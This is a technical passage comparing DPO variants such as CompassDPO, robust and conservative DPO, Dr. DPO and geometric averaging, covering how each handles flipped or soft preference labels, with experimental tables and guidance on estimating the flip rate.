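*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep every record. In each batch, it picks out a few records whose labels the policy strongly contradicts and mixes in the loss for the opposite label. This amounts to conservative DPO with a separate ε for each record. The correction starts only after 30% of training because early margins are a poor guide to which labels are wrong, and without the delay the method could do worse than plain DPO. It also partly caps the highest losses in the batch.

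For comparison, another version of the method removed the high-loss records altogether. This made Llama-3.2-3B slightly safer, but the model scored lower on MMLU-Pro and MT-Bench and refused more harmless questions. It had evidently been learning something useful from those records.

The flip experiment used Pythia-2.8B and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human judgments about which response is safer. Training lasted one epoch with β = 0.1. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answer safer than the preferred answer in the dataset. Before training, this rate was 40.2%.

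| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| Robust DPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.2% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% |

Dr. DPO, by Wu and colleagues, belongs to the same family as ROPO. It replaces the average loss with a more conservative objective that reduces the influence of high-loss records.

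Liu and colleagues describe DPO as highly sensitive to flips. Between the first column and the last, where 30% of labels are flipped, DPO loses 2.4 of the 4.1 points it had gained from training, or about 60%. CompassDPO loses more points, 4.8, but that is about a quarter of its gain. Dr. DPO also loses about a quarter of its gain.

On Llama-3-8B without flipped labels, robust DPO scored 82.1%, DPO 69.2% and conservative DPO 59.5%. Most of the gap between the methods exists before any labels are flipped, so resistance to artificial flips can't explain it. The original labels may contain many errors. Training every method for one epoch at the same learning rate may also have left DPO undertrained. The scores follow the order of how strongly the three losses keep pushing on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

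### Soft labels and geometric averaging

If annotators or a judge model supply an estimate p̂ of the preference probability, the loss can treat doubtful pairs differently from the start. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces the winner's probability in the DPO loss with π(y₁|x)^p̂ · π(y₂|x)^(1−p̂), and the loser's with the same expression with the exponents swapped. Most of the terms combine, and the loss becomes

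−log σ( (2p̂ − 1)m ).

A pair with p̂ = 1 gets the ordinary DPO loss. A tie gets a factor of zero, so it has no effect on training. At p̂ = 0.8 the factor is 0.6, which is equivalent to training that pair with β = 0.06 instead of 0.1.

The loss still falls forever as the margin grows, for any p̂ above one half. Geometric averaging slows the margin down at first, but in a long run the slowdown turns into its opposite, because a smaller effective β lets the gap grow further before the gradient fades. The one-pair calculation gives these margins:

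| Training time, relative to DPO reaching 1.39 | DPO | Geometric averaging, p̂ = 0.8 | Geometric averaging, p̂ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.09 | 0.22 |
| 35 | 5 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 15 | 54 |

So the method depends on stopping training early enough. A short run ranks the pairs by strength of preference, but a very long run gives the nearly tied pair the largest margin.

In the paper's experiments, a PaLM 2 model supplied the soft labels and a smaller one was trained as the policy. On Plasma Plan, a set of about 60,000 pairs of plans for everyday tasks, the policy trained with DPO beat the larger model's plans in 83.2% of comparisons, compared with 76.0% for conservative DPO using the soft labels and 85.5% for geometric averaging. On a version of the dataset with no pairs above p̂ = 0.8, the win rates were 84.8%, 68.6% and 86.9%, respectively.

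Conservative DPO has the theoretically correct target, since with soft labels its reward margin stops growing at the log-odds of p̂. It was the best of the three methods at predicting preferences between other models' outputs, but it wrote the worst plans. The paper attributes this to a mismatch of objectives. The evaluation always took the policy's most likely output, and even an accurate margin may be too small to change which output that is. The runs used one random seed per setting, and β was 0.3 for geometric averaging and 0.1 for the other two.

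### Why studies disagree about the damage

Liang and colleagues cite a figure from Yang Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) that raising the noise rate by 10% may cut DPO's win rate by 30%. In Liang and colleagues' own table, the win rate falls less steeply. The largest drop is for Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, where flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 56.8% to 42.4%, or about 7 points for each 10% of flips. The smallest is for Mistral on Alpaca, which lost 1.5 points at the same flip rate.

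Some of this disagreement comes from how many labels were already flipped before more were added. Raising the flip rate from 0 to 10% removes a fifth of the average signal in the labels, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all that is left. Im and Li's results also show a threshold effect, where accuracy barely changes while the signal is well above the sampling error and then drops quickly. The same 10% of flips can therefore have almost no effect on a large dataset with clear preferences but do a lot of damage on a small or confusing one. Public datasets may already be partway to the threshold. Im and Li cite estimates of 25% or more noise in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, although such figures probably count honest disagreement as error.

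Training for more epochs can also make wrong labels more harmful. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate with Mistral fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three, and with Llama-2 from 42.4% to 39.2%. With no added flips, Llama-2 improved from 49.0% to 53.6% in its second epoch. This pattern is consistent with the policy memorising flipped labels after its first pass through the data.

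Win rates also distort the comparison between datasets, because they depend on the opponent. Mistral's win rate fell more on UltraFeedback than on TL;DR in log-odds (0.70 versus 0.55), although it fell less in percentage points (7.9 versus 13.4). It started at 90.6% on UltraFeedback, against a weak opponent, and at 63.0% on TL;DR.

### When the flip rate is unknown

Robust DPO needs a value for ε, and a wrong value can be worse than none. If the developer assumes a rate ε′ and a share q of the recorded labels favour the first response, the policy's target preference with many labels is

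1/2 + (q − 1/2)/(1 − 2ε′).

If one response is truly preferred 80% of the time and 10% of labels are flipped, it wins in a fraction q = 0.74 of the observed labels. A loss that assumes the correct flip rate, ε = 0.1, recovers the target of 0.8. Assuming ε = 0.2 raises the target to 0.9, with a margin of 2.20. At ε = 0.26 the target reaches 1, and the best margin is infinite even with unlimited labels. Underestimating ε is safer than overestimating it, because at worst it gives DPO's own target.

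Labels alone can't be used to distinguish mistakes from honest disagreement. If people really split 80 to 20, robust DPO with ε′ = 0.2 would treat them as unanimous and ignore the minority's preference. On Anthropic's data, where the flip rate is unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues tried ε′ values from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on test pairs. With that value, robust DPO raised Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting level by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

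Test accuracy is a reasonable way to choose ε, because random flips in the test labels lower every policy's score without changing the order of the policies. But accuracy depends only on the sign of the margins, so the ε with the highest accuracy gives the best ranking and need not be the true flip rate. The held-out DPO loss doesn't help with the choice, because it is lowest when the policy reproduces the recorded shares, including the flips, and so favours making no correction.

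The other methods replace ε with a different guess. ROPO discards a fixed 20% of the records, and Liang and colleagues warn that this may be too many or too few when the noise rate is unknown. CompassDPO needs a limit on how much of each batch it may push towards the opposite label. A developer can get a better estimate of the error rate by having careful annotators relabel a random sample. With 500 pairs and a true error rate of 10%, the estimate would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, provided the annotators agree on the right labels.
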